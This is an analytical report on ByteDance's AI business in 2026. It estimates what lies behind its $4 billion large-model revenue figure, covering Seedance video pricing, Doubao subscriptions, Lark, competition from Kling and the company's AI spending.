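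ByteDance has since begun to offer rivals' models. On 29 October it gave companies with Doubao Work subscriptions access to models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, and it announced a wider release two weeks later. ifeng writes that the models differ in results, speed and cost, so users can choose one to suit the task. This suggests some customers prefer another company's model for some jobs, although cloud companies often sell competing products and ByteDance still earns money from the subscription.

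Customers who use a model only to write code faster can also leave easily, as Tan conceded. Leaving becomes harder once the model is part of their security or production systems.

Tan nevertheless expects language models to become a larger business than video in the long run. In Tan's view, language models are harder to sell in China partly because the country has relatively few strong business software companies. Such companies could turn a model into a finished product for customers that cannot build one themselves. China's many studios and creators fill this role for video models.

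### Other products and compute rental

Volcano Engine sells software for building and running agents. Its customers can create agents with Coze or AgentKit, or give staff access to them through HiAgent, a workspace that Xiamen University has used. ArkClaw is an agent that works inside messaging apps such as WeChat and Lark. Financial and medical firms, which must follow strict data rules, can buy a set of security products called AI Trust, according to Gu in *豆包2.1 Pro跨越“质变点”，火山引擎推动AI生产落地*.

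The company also sells conventional cloud services, such as servers and storage. Tan expects these to survive as part of a much larger AI cloud market. Renting out AI chips would fit alongside them.

ByteDance has not said whether the $4 billion includes compute rental. Caixin's wording suggests it does not, because Caixin attributes the figure to the "large-model business" and to average consumption, and a customer that rents chips may not run any ByteDance model.

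The $4 billion figure is also unlikely to cover everything Volcano Engine sells, given its earlier revenue. If Volcano Engine met its 2025 revenue target of 25 billion yuan, about 23.5 billion of that came from outside model services. Seedance added at least 12 billion a year at its June rate, which brings the total to more than 35 billion yuan, well above the 27.1 billion ($4 billion) that ByteDance announced. The figure could cover all of Volcano Engine only if it missed its 2025 target by about a third or its older business has since shrunk.

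ByteDance must therefore have left out a large part of Volcano Engine's revenue, most likely the conventional cloud services. It could still have included some income from renting out chips. For instance, if a customer reserved a group of chips for a month to run a Doubao model that nobody else could use, ByteDance could reasonably count the payment for those chips as revenue from its large models.

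## Video generation with Seedance

Seedance makes video with sound from a written description, still images or an existing clip. It earned more than half of Volcano Engine's model-service revenue in June 2026, by Tan's account, so it is probably the largest single product behind the $4 billion. Its biggest buyers in the first months were studios that make short dramas for phones.

### How length, resolution and frame rate become a price

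Volcano Engine bills video by the token, as it does text, but a video token measures picture area and time. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*, a guide from a company that resells access to video models, gives the formula:

tokens = (input seconds + output seconds) × width × height × frames per second ÷ 1,024

Width and height are in pixels. Input seconds count only if the customer supplies a video for the model to edit or follow. One second of 720p video (1,280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames a second comes to 21,600 tokens. Each token therefore covers 1,024 pixels of one frame, the area of a square 32 pixels wide.

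TechNode (2026) reported in March that Volcano Engine's list price for Seedance 2.0 was 46 yuan per million tokens, or 28 yuan if the customer supplied a video. A 15-second clip used about 308,880 tokens, so it cost 14.2 yuan at the higher price, or 0.95 yuan a second.

Doubling a clip's length or frame rate doubles its price. Resolution has a larger effect, because a 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and a 4K frame has nine times as many. The token rate also varies with resolution. The table applies the formula to the rates in *Seedance 2.0 Pricing*, a page from Segmind, another reseller, for video made from text or images.

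| Resolution | Tokens per second | US dollars per million tokens | US dollars per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | 10,044 | 7.37 | 4.44 |
| 720p | 21,600 | 7.37 | 9.55 |
| 1080p | 48,600 | 8.11 | 23.63 |
| 4K | 194,400 | 4.21 | 49.11 |

A minute of 4K video has nine times as many pixels as a minute of 720p but costs only about five times as much, because the rate per token is lower for 4K.

Supplying a video also lowers the rate per token but usually raises the total cost. BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business outside China, charges $10.70 per million tokens for the newer Seedance 2.5 without video input and $6.40 with it, according to CometAPI, a reseller. Five seconds of 720p output costs $1.156 without video input and between $1.244 and $4.838 with it. The highest figure matches the lower rate applied to 35 seconds of video, made up of 30 seconds of input and five of output.

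Seedance 2.5 costs more than 2.0 in China too, at about 1.5 times the token rate on Volcano Engine, according to APIYI (2026), also a reseller.

### The cost of a finished minute

At March prices, one minute of Seedance 2.0 video cost 57 yuan if the customer used every second. Few customers can, because a character's face may change between shots or an object may move unnaturally, and the director then has to try again. CometAPI reports that BytePlus charges only for clips that the model generates successfully. A clip that the director rejects still counts as a success, so the customer pays for it.

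The table shows how discarded attempts raise the cost of one finished minute. It uses Volcano Engine's price for Seedance 2.0 and BytePlus's price for 2.5, both at 720p without video input.

| Attempts per usable clip | Seedance 2.0 (yuan) | Seedance 2.5 (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 14 |
| 2 | 114 | 28 |
| 3 | 170 | 42 |
| 5 | 284 | 69 |

Three attempts per usable clip may be a reasonable guess. When Tan compared Seedance with filmed advertising, he put its cost at a few yuan per second, whereas the list price for one attempt was just under one yuan. Discarded clips could explain the difference, but higher resolution could also contribute, since each attempt costs more than twice as much at 1080p.

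Longer clips cost more to redo. According to Atlas Cloud, Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds of video at once. At BytePlus's 720p price, a clip of that length costs $6.93. If the last five seconds are unusable and a studio starts again, it pays another $6.93. The studio can reduce this cost by generating shorter clips, but then it has to keep characters and lighting consistent across more of them.

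None of these figures includes the people who write the script, adjust the instructions, choose between clips and edit the result.

### More than 1 billion yuan a month

Seedance 2.0's revenue passed 1 billion yuan a month within about three months of its release, Wang reported in Wallstreetcn. That is at least 44% of the 2.26 billion yuan a month underlying ByteDance's $4 billion AI revenue figure.

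That share is an inference, because ByteDance has not published one and Wang's figure probably describes May, while ByteDance's describes July. Wang wrote that Seedance was still growing in June, so its share in July may well have been higher. It would have been lower if Seedance's sales fell in early summer or if ByteDance left some of them out of the $4 billion.

Tan's statement about June supports a share of around half, provided that most of the $4 billion comes from model services.

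Video brings in this revenue from a very small share of ByteDance's tokens. At 46 yuan per million, 1 billion yuan buys 21.7 trillion tokens, or about 0.7 trillion a day. That is 0.4% of the daily total for Doubao models in June. Discounts or heavy use of editing at 28 yuan per million would raise the volume, but the share would still be below 1%.

The same 1 billion yuan would pay for 17.6 million minutes of 720p video, or more than 33 years of footage. If customers kept one clip in three, they produced nearly 6 million minutes of finished video in a month.

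### Why makers of short dramas buy so much

A short drama is a serial made for phones, usually with episodes of a minute or two. Studios make them quickly and in large numbers. For a conventional production, they pay for locations, extras, visual effects and a lot of editing. According to Wang, one drama commonly costs hundreds of thousands of yuan and can cost more than a million.

When Wang wrote, Seedance 2.0 was replacing only some shots. Studios used it for scenery without actors, complicated transitions, and medium or long shots where nobody would notice whether an actor's lips matched the words. Close-ups with dialogue were harder to replace. Even so, a studio could spend a few hours adjusting instructions instead of several days filming, and it saved on travel, locations and crew.

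Studios accept Seedance's prices, which are high compared with those of text models, because video generation would take up only a small part of a drama's budget. Suppose a studio generates every shot of a 100-minute drama with Seedance 2.0 and keeps one clip in three. At the prices above, it would pay ByteDance about 17,000 yuan, less than 6% of the 300,000 yuan the drama would otherwise cost to make. At five attempts per clip, it would pay 28,000 yuan, still less than 10%.

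Nearly everyone in the industry appears to use Seedance. The head of a short-drama company told Wang that mainstream production teams generally used it. Xiangxianzhi's *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* (2026), a column in DoNews, put the share at nearly 95% in November, but does not explain who measured this or how. Such a figure would not distinguish a studio that uses Seedance for one transition from one that generates whole episodes with it.

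The research firm DataEye expected China's AI short-drama market to reach 40 billion yuan in 2026, with more than 600 million viewers, according to The Next Web.

### Scarce chips and contract customers

Wang reported that after the long queues of the Spring Festival holiday, Volcano Engine gradually moved computing capacity from free users to businesses, starting with those that had cooperation agreements. In early March, its website still limited direct access to internal use and a first group of invited companies, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026).

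A free user's 15-second clip needs as much computing power as a studio's clip of the same length and resolution. So when chips are scarce, each free clip can cost Volcano Engine a sale worth 14 yuan at list price. A million free clips a day would displace up to 14 million yuan of sales daily, or about 420 million a month.

Contract customers also had a reason to pay for predictable delivery times, because a studio loses money if its actors and editors have to wait hours for a clip. Businesses normally test a cloud service for a long time before they buy it, but Wang found that Seedance's quality persuaded many of them to pay.

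Because of the shortage, early sales also understated demand. Some of the growth since then may have come from Volcano Engine adding chips rather than from more customers wanting the model.

### Copyright complaints and the launch abroad

Soon after the release in February, users made videos with recognisable Hollywood characters. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major American studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter that month, according to ifeng's *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026).

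ByteDance suspended the features that let users copy a real person's face or generate well-known characters. On 16 March it halted the international rollout while it strengthened its safeguards, according to the digest of Caixin Global's article on ByteDance's AI business. Developers outside China and a few other Asian markets still did not have full access, so most of the billion yuan a month that Wang reported in June came from those markets.

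ByteDance later opened the model to more users abroad. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists ways to buy access: a paid tier of the video editor CapCut, ByteDance's Dreamina website, BytePlus and outside resellers. CapCut blocks uploaded images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters, and Seedance's videos carry an invisible watermark.

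One reseller, the American start-up Higgsfield, charges $0.30 per second for 720p video from Seedance 2.0. That is about twice Volcano Engine's list price in China, but Higgsfield keeps part of what it charges. The company has about 150 employees and no video model of its own, according to TMTPost's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* (2026). It sells access to Seedance alongside Google's Veo and Kuaishou's Kling.

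On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA signed a global memorandum of understanding. When Seedance 2.5 later came out, the MPA acknowledged ByteDance's progress on protecting copyright. Disney also reached an agreement with TikTok in August that lets creators use characters and clips from hundreds of Marvel, Pixar, *Star Wars* and other titles. Their videos can appear on TikTok and on Verts, Disney+'s vertical video channel. The programme starts in the United States, according to *消息称字节Seedance海外收入占比已达50%* (Yang, 2026).

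### Half of revenue from abroad

On 3 November, 36Kr reported that Seedance's overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months and now made up half of its total revenue. National Business Daily (Li Yutong, 2026, *Seedance海外收入占比已达50% 腾讯位列Seedance中国区客户前三*) and Yicai (Lü, 2026, *Seedance海外收入半年近5倍增长，腾讯位列国内客户前三*) published the same figures that day. 36Kr and Li cite a person close to Volcano Engine, and Lü cites an industry insider, so all three reports may rely on one source.

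Wang's figure allows a rough estimate of the amounts. Suppose Seedance earned 1 billion yuan in May and its Chinese revenue has not changed since. For overseas revenue to grow fivefold and reach half of the total, it must have risen from about 170 million yuan a month to 830 million. Total revenue would then be nearly 1.7 billion yuan a month. If Chinese revenue had instead doubled, the total would be almost 2.9 billion.

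Both ifeng and Yang connect the overseas growth with the copyright agreements. The memorandum may have reassured film companies and advertisers, but ByteDance signed it only after half of the six months had passed. The Disney agreement is with TikTok, and neither article says that creators have to make their videos with Seedance. A simpler explanation for much of the growth is that many customers abroad could not buy the model in the spring.

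Copyright could still limit sales. Wang notes that strict filters can hinder legitimate work, while weak ones expose ByteDance to legal claims. A filter might, for example, reject an actor's face that a customer has permission to use.

### Dependence on short dramas

Wang calls short dramas the largest contributor to Seedance's revenue but gives no percentage. At 1 billion yuan a month, Seedance would earn 12 billion a year, or 30% of the 40-billion-yuan market that DataEye forecasts for AI short dramas. Studios are unlikely to spend that much of the industry's income on one model, since they also have to pay staff and advertise their dramas, so other customers probably matter too. The comparison is loose because DataEye may define the market differently.

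Later reports on customers support this. Internet companies were the main buyers in China by November. TechNode reported that Tencent was among the top three customers by token use and revenue, and that the video site Bilibili was in the top ten. Some of these companies may use Seedance to make short dramas, so the list does not measure how far ByteDance has moved beyond short dramas.

More than a quarter of Seedance's Chinese customers are outside the internet sector, in fields such as manufacturing, education, health care and energy, according to ifeng. This figure counts every customer equally, however much they spend, so it doesn't show how much of Seedance's revenue comes from those fields.

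Short-drama production was still rising in the autumn. On Kuaishou, a video app that competes with Douyin, the number of dramas active each day was more than 350% higher in September than in January, according to Yicai's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Marketing spending by drama makers and similar content businesses had more than doubled in a year. But cheap production lets more studios compete for the same viewers. If many of them lose money and close, Seedance would lose sales even while remaining the industry's preferred tool.

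The overseas business gives ByteDance some protection against a slump in China, but not against customers everywhere switching to a better or cheaper model.

### Competition from Kling

Kling, Kuaishou's video model, is the rival with the easiest revenue to follow. The 2025 amounts below come from The Standard's *Kuaishou Technology posts 167pc rise in net profit for nine months*, and those for the first half of 2026 come from TechNode's report on Kuaishou's results. The last row is a brokers' forecast that Xiangxianzhi cites.

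| Quarter | Kling revenue (million yuan) | Monthly average (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | over 300 | over 100 |
| January–March 2026 | about 650 | about 217 |
| April–June 2026 | over 850 | over 283 |
| July–September 2026 | about 850 (forecast) | about 283 |

Seedance earned more in one spring month than Kling did in the whole second quarter. Kling's sales still rose 30% from the first quarter to the second, so Seedance's revenue did not come only from customers who left Kling. The market for both models was growing, although the forecast suggests that Kling's growth then stopped.

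TMTPost's *可灵成不了Seedance* (2026) describes how quickly Seedance overtook Kuaishou's Kling. In 2025 Kling earned more than 1 billion yuan, over 70% of it abroad, and was the only Chinese video model that could compete directly with the American company Runway. Kuaishou announced an annualised run rate of $240 million for Kling in December. Two months later ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, which was soon earning several times as much, though a competitor could overtake it just as quickly.

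Kuaishou has since released Kling 4.0, which also generates up to 30 seconds at a time. It may appeal to studios mainly because users can change part of a clip without regenerating all of it, which would reduce the cost of discarded attempts. A faster and cheaper version, Kling 4.0 Flash, is aimed at short dramas and advertising.

National Business Daily's *快手三季报B面* (2026) reports that Kling's sales rose after the full release in October. It attributes the sales to subscriptions and to companies that build the model into their own software, but gives no amount. ITBear's transcript of Kuaishou's results call, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), mentions an animated feature film that used Kling in its 4K production.

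Kling also has money to win customers back. It lost about 1.9 billion yuan in 2025, but in October it finished raising $3 billion, according to Xiangxianzhi. Customers that buy through a reseller such as Higgsfield can try Kling without opening a new account, and a studio can use different models for different shots in the same drama.

Seedance had strong advantages in its first year. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that version 2.0 ranked in the top two on both the Arena AI and Artificial Analysis video leaderboards, while OpenAI was retreating from the field. Short-drama studios also use Seedance widely, so many editors already know how to get good results from it. If rivals still took a third of the 1 billion yuan a month that Wang reported, ByteDance's annual run rate would fall by about $0.6 billion, or 15%.

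## Doubao subscriptions and Lark

ByteDance also earns money from direct users of its AI, including people who subscribe to the Doubao chatbot or shop through it and companies that pay for Lark. Because this revenue comes from monthly fees and commissions rather than token sales, it is harder to tell whether the $4 billion includes it. Huxiu's inference implies that consumers account for less than a tenth of the total.

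### Doubao's users

Doubao had 227 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Caixin Global. TMTPost reported QuestMobile counts of 368 million in May 2026 and 382 million in June. By October the figure was 419 million, according to a later TMTPost article.

Another tracker, AI产品榜 (AI Product Rankings), put the May figure at only 330 million, down 1.81%, or about 6 million users, from April. Yicai called this the first drop since Doubao began to grow quickly. It came in the month after prices for paid plans appeared in Apple's app store. QuestMobile's record count for June suggests the pricing news did no lasting damage.

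People may be using the app a little less, however. QuestMobile's average fell from 144 minutes per user in June to 133 in September.

### Paid plans

ByteDance launched the professional version of Doubao on 24 June 2026. KrASIA's *ByteDance explores AI monetization for Doubao with paid subscription tiers* gives the prices from the app store listing, and the monthly prices were the same at launch.

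| Plan | Yuan per month | Yuan per year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68 (about $10) | 688 |
| Enhanced | 200 (about $29) | 2,048 |
| Premium | 500 (about $74) | 5,088 |

Subscribers get higher usage limits and an agent that runs on Doubao 2.1 Pro. The agent can operate the user's computer, browse the web and run scheduled tasks, according to Jiemian's *ByteDance launches paid Doubao Pro plans with AI agent capabilities*. Search, writing, image generation, and voice and video chat remain free, and free users can try the professional features up to a limit.

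Early subscribers who spoke to ifeng had mixed opinions of the paid plans. A blogger on the standard plan uses Doubao to collect and analyse articles from competing accounts. The paid version did this several times faster than the free one, and the blogger found no errors, but the allowance ran out after a few spreadsheets and took hours to recover. An online seller on the 200-yuan plan said the plan brought in at least 2,000 yuan a month in extra income, while a chemistry teacher found even 68 yuan painful to pay.

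Many people objected to paying at all. In a Weibo poll that Huxiu cites, 88,000 of 91,000 voters said they would not pay. The voters chose to take part, so the poll is a poor guide to Doubao's users. Free alternatives are a more serious obstacle. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao were free when Doubao's plans came out, as AFP's *ByteDance rolls out paid subscriptions for China’s largest AI chatbot* (2026) noted.

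### What subscriptions could bring in

ByteDance had not disclosed the number of paying users or their spending by October. If 1% of the 382 million users in June took the standard plan, the sum would be:

382 million × 1% = 3.82 million subscribers

3.82 million × 68 yuan × 12 months = 3.12 billion yuan a year

That is about $460 million, or 11.5% of the $4 billion run rate. If all of them paid for a year in advance, the total would fall to 2.63 billion yuan, or $387 million. App stores may also keep part of the money.

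Morgan Stanley's estimate of Doubao's subscription revenue runs from $101 million to $1.5 billion a year. The low figure is based on 0.3% of 345 million users paying, and the high one on 3% of 525 million. Both work out to a little under $100 per subscriber, close to the yearly price of the standard plan, so the bank seems to assume that few people will choose the more expensive plans.

ChatGPT took three years to turn 6.1% of its users into subscribers, according to TMTPost. If the same share of Doubao's June users subscribed to the standard plan, they would pay $2.8 billion a year, still less than ByteDance's existing large-model revenue run rate.

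It is not publicly known whether the $4 billion includes subscriptions. It could, since July was the first full month of subscription sales. But the phrase "average consumption" fits subscriptions badly, because a subscriber pays 68 yuan whether or not they use the allowance. If ByteDance included subscriptions and Huxiu is right about the consumer share, Doubao had at most 3.3 million standard subscribers in July, or 0.9% of its users. This limit is rough because Huxiu inferred the share partly from Doubao's income before the paid plans.

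The number of people with access to the professional version may overstate how many pay for it, because two days after the launch ByteDance offered users of its Doubao AI phone a free allowance that lasted until the end of the year.

### Shopping and advertising in the chatbot

Doubao began connecting to Douyin's online shop in October 2025. Since March 2026, users have been able to ask for a product, choose one and pay without leaving the chatbot. ByteDance earns a commission on each sale.

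In the first half of 2026, these sales came to about 10 million yuan a day, according to LatePost figures cited by TMTPost. Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day from them, an average commission of below 10%. Over a year, that would be less than 365 million yuan ($54 million), or at most 1.3% of the $4 billion. ByteDance probably left this income out of the total, since commissions on goods are not revenue from model use.

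ByteDance promoted shopping through Doubao more heavily before the Singles' Day sales in November. Doubao began to show live shopping broadcasts from Douyin and sent users unsolicited coupons. It also paid for its own discounts. Milk that cost 113 yuan on Douyin cost 102 yuan through Doubao. At a commission below 10%, the 11-yuan discount would exceed Doubao's earnings on the sale, so the aim was presumably to get people used to shopping there.

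ByteDance has tested other services in the app, including ride-hailing in Beijing and Hangzhou and offers from local businesses.

Conventional advertising is harder to add. Yicai argues that a chatbot carries out a whole task for the user, and that an advertisement in the middle would spoil it. Users also spend little time in Doubao. Two-fifths of visits in June lasted less than three minutes, according to ifeng, while people spend well over an hour and a half a day on Douyin. But OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT early in 2026 and reached a run rate of more than $1 billion within 200 days, so these obstacles can be overcome. Recommendations that earn Doubao a commission are already close to advertisements.

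### CapCut and TRAE

ByteDance also sells access to its models inside the video editor CapCut and the coding tool TRAE.

ByteDance did not say in its July statement how it treated tokens used by its own apps, including Doubao, CapCut and TRAE. When a CapCut subscriber makes a Seedance clip, for example, the subscriber pays CapCut, and no outside customer pays Volcano Engine for the tokens. The same question arises when a user asks TRAE to fix a program.

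### The July reorganisation

Lark was a separate business until 30 July 2026, when ByteDance split its staff into three groups.

Lark's product team joined Doubao's under Zhao Qi, who already ran the chatbot, and Lark's head, Xie Xin, now reports to Zhao. Lark's marketing, sales and customer service staff joined Volcano Engine's in a new unit called the Creativity Service Platform, according to ifeng. Tan Dai runs the unit, which sells model services and workplace software. Lark's engineers moved to Flow, ByteDance's division for AI apps, The Next Web reported.

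ByteDance told Caixin that it wanted Doubao, Lark and Volcano Engine to work together more closely on products for businesses. Huxiu reported that the three had developed overlapping products without sharing their capabilities, and that several sales teams approached the same customer. It also reported that Doubao was weak at complex office work and tasks shared by several colleagues, which were Lark's strengths. ByteDance said existing Lark products and services would stay the same.

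Xie used to report directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, but the change put Zhao and Zhu Jun, the head of AI, between them, according to another Huxiu article. Zhao took over Doubao in September 2025 and had previously worked on advertising and user growth, which is useful experience for an app with hundreds of millions of users and little income.

### Lark's revenue

Lark was growing quickly when ByteDance broke it up. Huxiu puts Lark's 2025 revenue at more than 3 billion yuan ($440 million) and its growth in the second quarter of 2026 at over 100%, but gives no source for either figure. Ding describes the 3 billion yuan as annual recurring revenue. If that is right, Lark's recognised revenue for 2025 was probably lower.

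In September, Lark said that its ARR had grown 2.5 times as fast in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn. This multiple compares growth rates, not ARR itself. Growth of 40% in the earlier period, for instance, would imply 100% in the later one, which would match Huxiu's figure. More than 90% of new customers also bought Lark's AI products.

Most of Lark's revenue is probably outside the $4 billion. Companies used Lark long before it had AI features, and it was still separate from Doubao and Volcano Engine for almost all of July. ByteDance might have counted Lark's AI products, or the model use behind them. Whether the figure includes all of Lark's revenue could make a large difference. If Lark's sales had doubled from 3 billion yuan, they would be at an annual rate of 6 billion yuan, or 22% of the large-model figure.

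### Business customers since July

On 24 August, ByteDance began moving the teams behind TRAE and the agent builder Coze into Doubao. The next day it launched an assistant called Doubao Work. It breaks a job into steps and uses other software to complete them, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026).

Liang explained the strategy at a Lark conference on 15 September. Wu (2026), in *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：豆包、飞书与火山引擎整合后 将加大企业市场投入*, reported that Liang promised more resources for business customers. Liang said agents had become good enough to use at the end of 2025 but needed to work closely with both the models and the place where people do their jobs. Lark provides that place, and it already holds the company documents and access permissions that an agent would need to prepare a sales report, for example. Companies that want to build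 their own agents can buy models and computing from Volcano Engine and connect the agents to Lark.

Lark's new version made such connections easier. It opened 767 functions to agents, up from 247 in March, so an agent can join a group chat, edit a spreadsheet or request an approval.

ByteDance was also moving staff away from chat, Doubao's original purpose. It was cutting its roughly 50-person chat team by about half, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). Some were to join the teams for Lark and for making money from Doubao.

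Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users by 18 November, according to ByteDance figures reported in Li's *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (2026). Outside trackers had found far fewer in September. QuestMobile counted about 2 million monthly users for Doubao Work on PCs and 32 million for Tencent's WorkBuddy across three platforms, according to DoNews' *800万对1000万，腾讯字节又在AI办公杠上了* (2026). DoNews cautions that Doubao Work was still new and growing fast that month.

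Caixin's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026) judged Doubao Work better than WorkBuddy at making money. The published totals do not clearly support this. Doubao Work's 2 billion yuan in ARR is 250 yuan per daily user, while WorkBuddy's $500 million run rate is about 340 yuan for each of its 10 million daily users. However, ByteDance's figure covers only business customers and Tencent annualised a single week, so the comparison could change if both used the same method.

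Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the business AI supplier AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese companies were not yet fully in the habit of paying for software subscriptions. They want evidence that AI will cut costs, and providing it often means adapting the AI to each customer's work.

The July figure cannot include Doubao Work subscriptions, because the product did not yet exist. ByteDance was already testing a business edition of Doubao with some Lark customers, but any income from it in July was probably small.

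### Advertising on Douyin and TikTok

ByteDance also uses AI to choose which advertisements people see. The system estimates how likely each viewer is to click or buy, then weighs that against what each advertiser will pay.

Suppose an advertiser pays ByteDance 20 yuan per sale and 1,000 views produce 10 sales. ByteDance earns 200 yuan. If a better model finds more suitable viewers and the same number of views produces 11 sales, ByteDance earns 220 yuan.

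The extra 20 yuan is advertising revenue and appears to fall outside the $4 billion, since the advertiser has not bought or used a model. If a shop makes a commercial with Seedance through Volcano Engine, the money it pays for Seedance counts as model revenue, but the money it pays to show the commercial on Douyin counts as advertising revenue.

A small improvement in advertising could be worth more than the large-model business. If half of ByteDance's roughly $240 billion a year came from advertising, a 3.3% gain would bring in another $4 billion.

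Extra advertising revenue would probably be more profitable than revenue from model services. ByteDance already has the viewers and the advertising space, so its main extra cost is the computing needed to choose better advertisements. Selling model services requires more computing for every extra token. The advantage would shrink if the new advertising system needed many more chips.

The gain is hard to measure because advertising also grows when users spend more time on an app or shops raise their budgets. ByteDance could separate the effects by using the old system for some viewers and the new one for others, then comparing sales. Tencent, which also has a large advertising business, has credited AI with part of its growth.

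## What it costs ByteDance to earn this revenue

ByteDance has not published the costs or profit of its large-model business. Its reported spending plans for 2026 range from about 6 to 17.5 times the $4 billion run rate. But that money also pays for free chatbot use, new models and equipment that will last for years, so outsiders cannot tell whether the business makes money.

### From chips to tokens

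ByteDance needs AI chips, servers, memory, network equipment, and buildings with power and cooling to run its finished models, a process called *inference*. It buys some of this and rents the rest. The cost of inference grows with use. Training, in which a new model learns from data, uses similar chips before the model can earn anything, and its cost doesn't depend on how many customers sign up later.

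An H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, costs about $20,000, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, which relays a Financial Times report. If ByteDance ran one for five years, the chip would cost 74.4 yuan a day. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.2 kilowatts, and electricity costs 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, power would add 14.4 yuan, for a total of 88.8 yuan a day.

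Volcano Engine quotes 1.96 yuan per million tokens for coding and agent work. At that price, the chip would have to process about 45 million tokens a day, or more than 500 a second, to cover this cost. If it ran Seedance 2.0 instead, it would have to produce just over six 15-second clips a day at the March list price. ByteDance does not disclose how much work its chips do. The real cost is higher, because the example leaves out the rest of the server, the building and the staff.

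Most of the 88.8 yuan is due even when the chip is idle. A chip that runs half the day therefore costs nearly twice as much per token as one that runs all day.

Serving free users of the Doubao app takes the same chips as serving paying customers. If the app's computing costs 30 million yuan a day, in line with LatePost's estimate, it would cost about 11 billion yuan a year, far more than the app earns from shopping commissions.

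### Margins on model services

*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service. For model services, the direct cost is mainly inference, so a healthy gross margin could still leave too little to pay for training. ByteDance has not released a gross margin for Volcano Engine's model services, and none appears to have leaked.

Higher flagship prices probably helped the margin in 2026, and Volcano Engine had little reason to sell capacity at a loss while chips were scarce. Undisclosed discounts would have reduced the margin. If a service with a list price of 100 yuan costs 60 yuan to provide, its gross margin is 40%, but a 20% discount cuts that to 25%.

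In the September quarter, Alibaba's cloud arm earned a 14.5% profit margin, while the unit containing its AI lab and chatbot lost 10.5 billion yuan, partly because of inference costs, according to ifeng.

### The AI budget for 2026

In March, Caixin Global put ByteDance's AI budget for the year at nearly 160 billion yuan. The figure comes from the site's AI-generated summary of the article.

| Purpose | Billion yuan |
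|---|---|
| Chips | over 80 |
| Upgrades to language models, and applications | 20 |
| Recruiting AI specialists, and research and development | 5 |
| Not itemised | under 55 |

The last row is what remains of the total. Data centres and the equipment around the chips probably account for much of it.

By May, ByteDance had raised the plan to more than 200 billion yuan, according to two people cited in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One of them attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and to rising memory chip prices, so some of the extra 40 billion yuan would buy the same equipment at a higher price. If chips still took more than half of the budget, they would cost over 100 billion yuan, but Feng gives no new breakdown.

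Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported a much larger figure. ByteDance was still considering spending up to $70 billion in August and had discussed $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions stayed good, according to ifeng's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). Neither article says the company had approved the spending.

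| Date of report | Plan for 2026 (billion yuan) | Multiple of the 27.1 billion yuan run rate |
|---|---|---|
| March | nearly 160 | 5.9 |
| 9 May | over 200 | over 7.4 |
| 27 May | up to 475 ($70 billion) | up to 17.5 |

The reports may not measure the same thing. Caixin Global's total includes recruitment and model development. Feng describes both the 160 billion and the 200 billion yuan as capital expenditure, which normally means spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The $70 billion covers all of the company's capital spending, although the stated reason for the increase is data centres and other AI infrastructure.

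### Why the budget is not a loss

ByteDance would be spending more than 7 yuan to earn 1 yuan, as the second row of the table seems to show, only if the equipment wore out within a year and served only paying customers.

Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, and the yearly charge is called *depreciation*. If 200 billion yuan of equipment lasts five years, depreciation is 40 billion yuan a year. Some of the equipment also runs the Doubao app, trains new models and perhaps chooses videos on Douyin and TikTok, so only the share used to serve customers belongs in the cost of model services.

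The next table shows what that part could cost per year. It treats the whole 200 billion yuan as equipment.

| Share serving paying customers | Four-year life (billion yuan) | Six-year life (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 25.0 |

Only one of the six results exceeds the 27.1 billion yuan run rate. But the results exclude electricity, staff, training and equipment from earlier years, so the other five do not all imply a profit. ByteDance is also buying for future customers. A data centre paid for in 2026 may be used mostly in 2027 or later, when revenue could be much higher.

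Unlike the price of purchased chips, rent is a cost in the period when ByteDance uses the capacity. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance was spending billions of dollars to lease overseas data centres, where it trains models and serves foreign customers, according to The Standard. Growth overseas could therefore reduce profit sooner than growth that relies on purchased chips.

### The dispute over 2025 profit

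In *ByteDance's Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, Lv (2026) reported that ByteDance's net profit fell more than 70% in 2025, from $33 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion by Lv's estimate. A source cited in the article blamed heavier spending on computing, infrastructure and research in the second half of the year. ByteDance had not confirmed the figures.

Li Liang of Douyin instead mainly blamed preferred stock and options. Accounting rules can require a company to treat preferred shares as a liability. When the company's value rises, so does the liability, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash. For example, if investors hold preferred shares worth $40 billion and their value rises by half, the company records a $20 billion loss. Staff options can have a similar effect.

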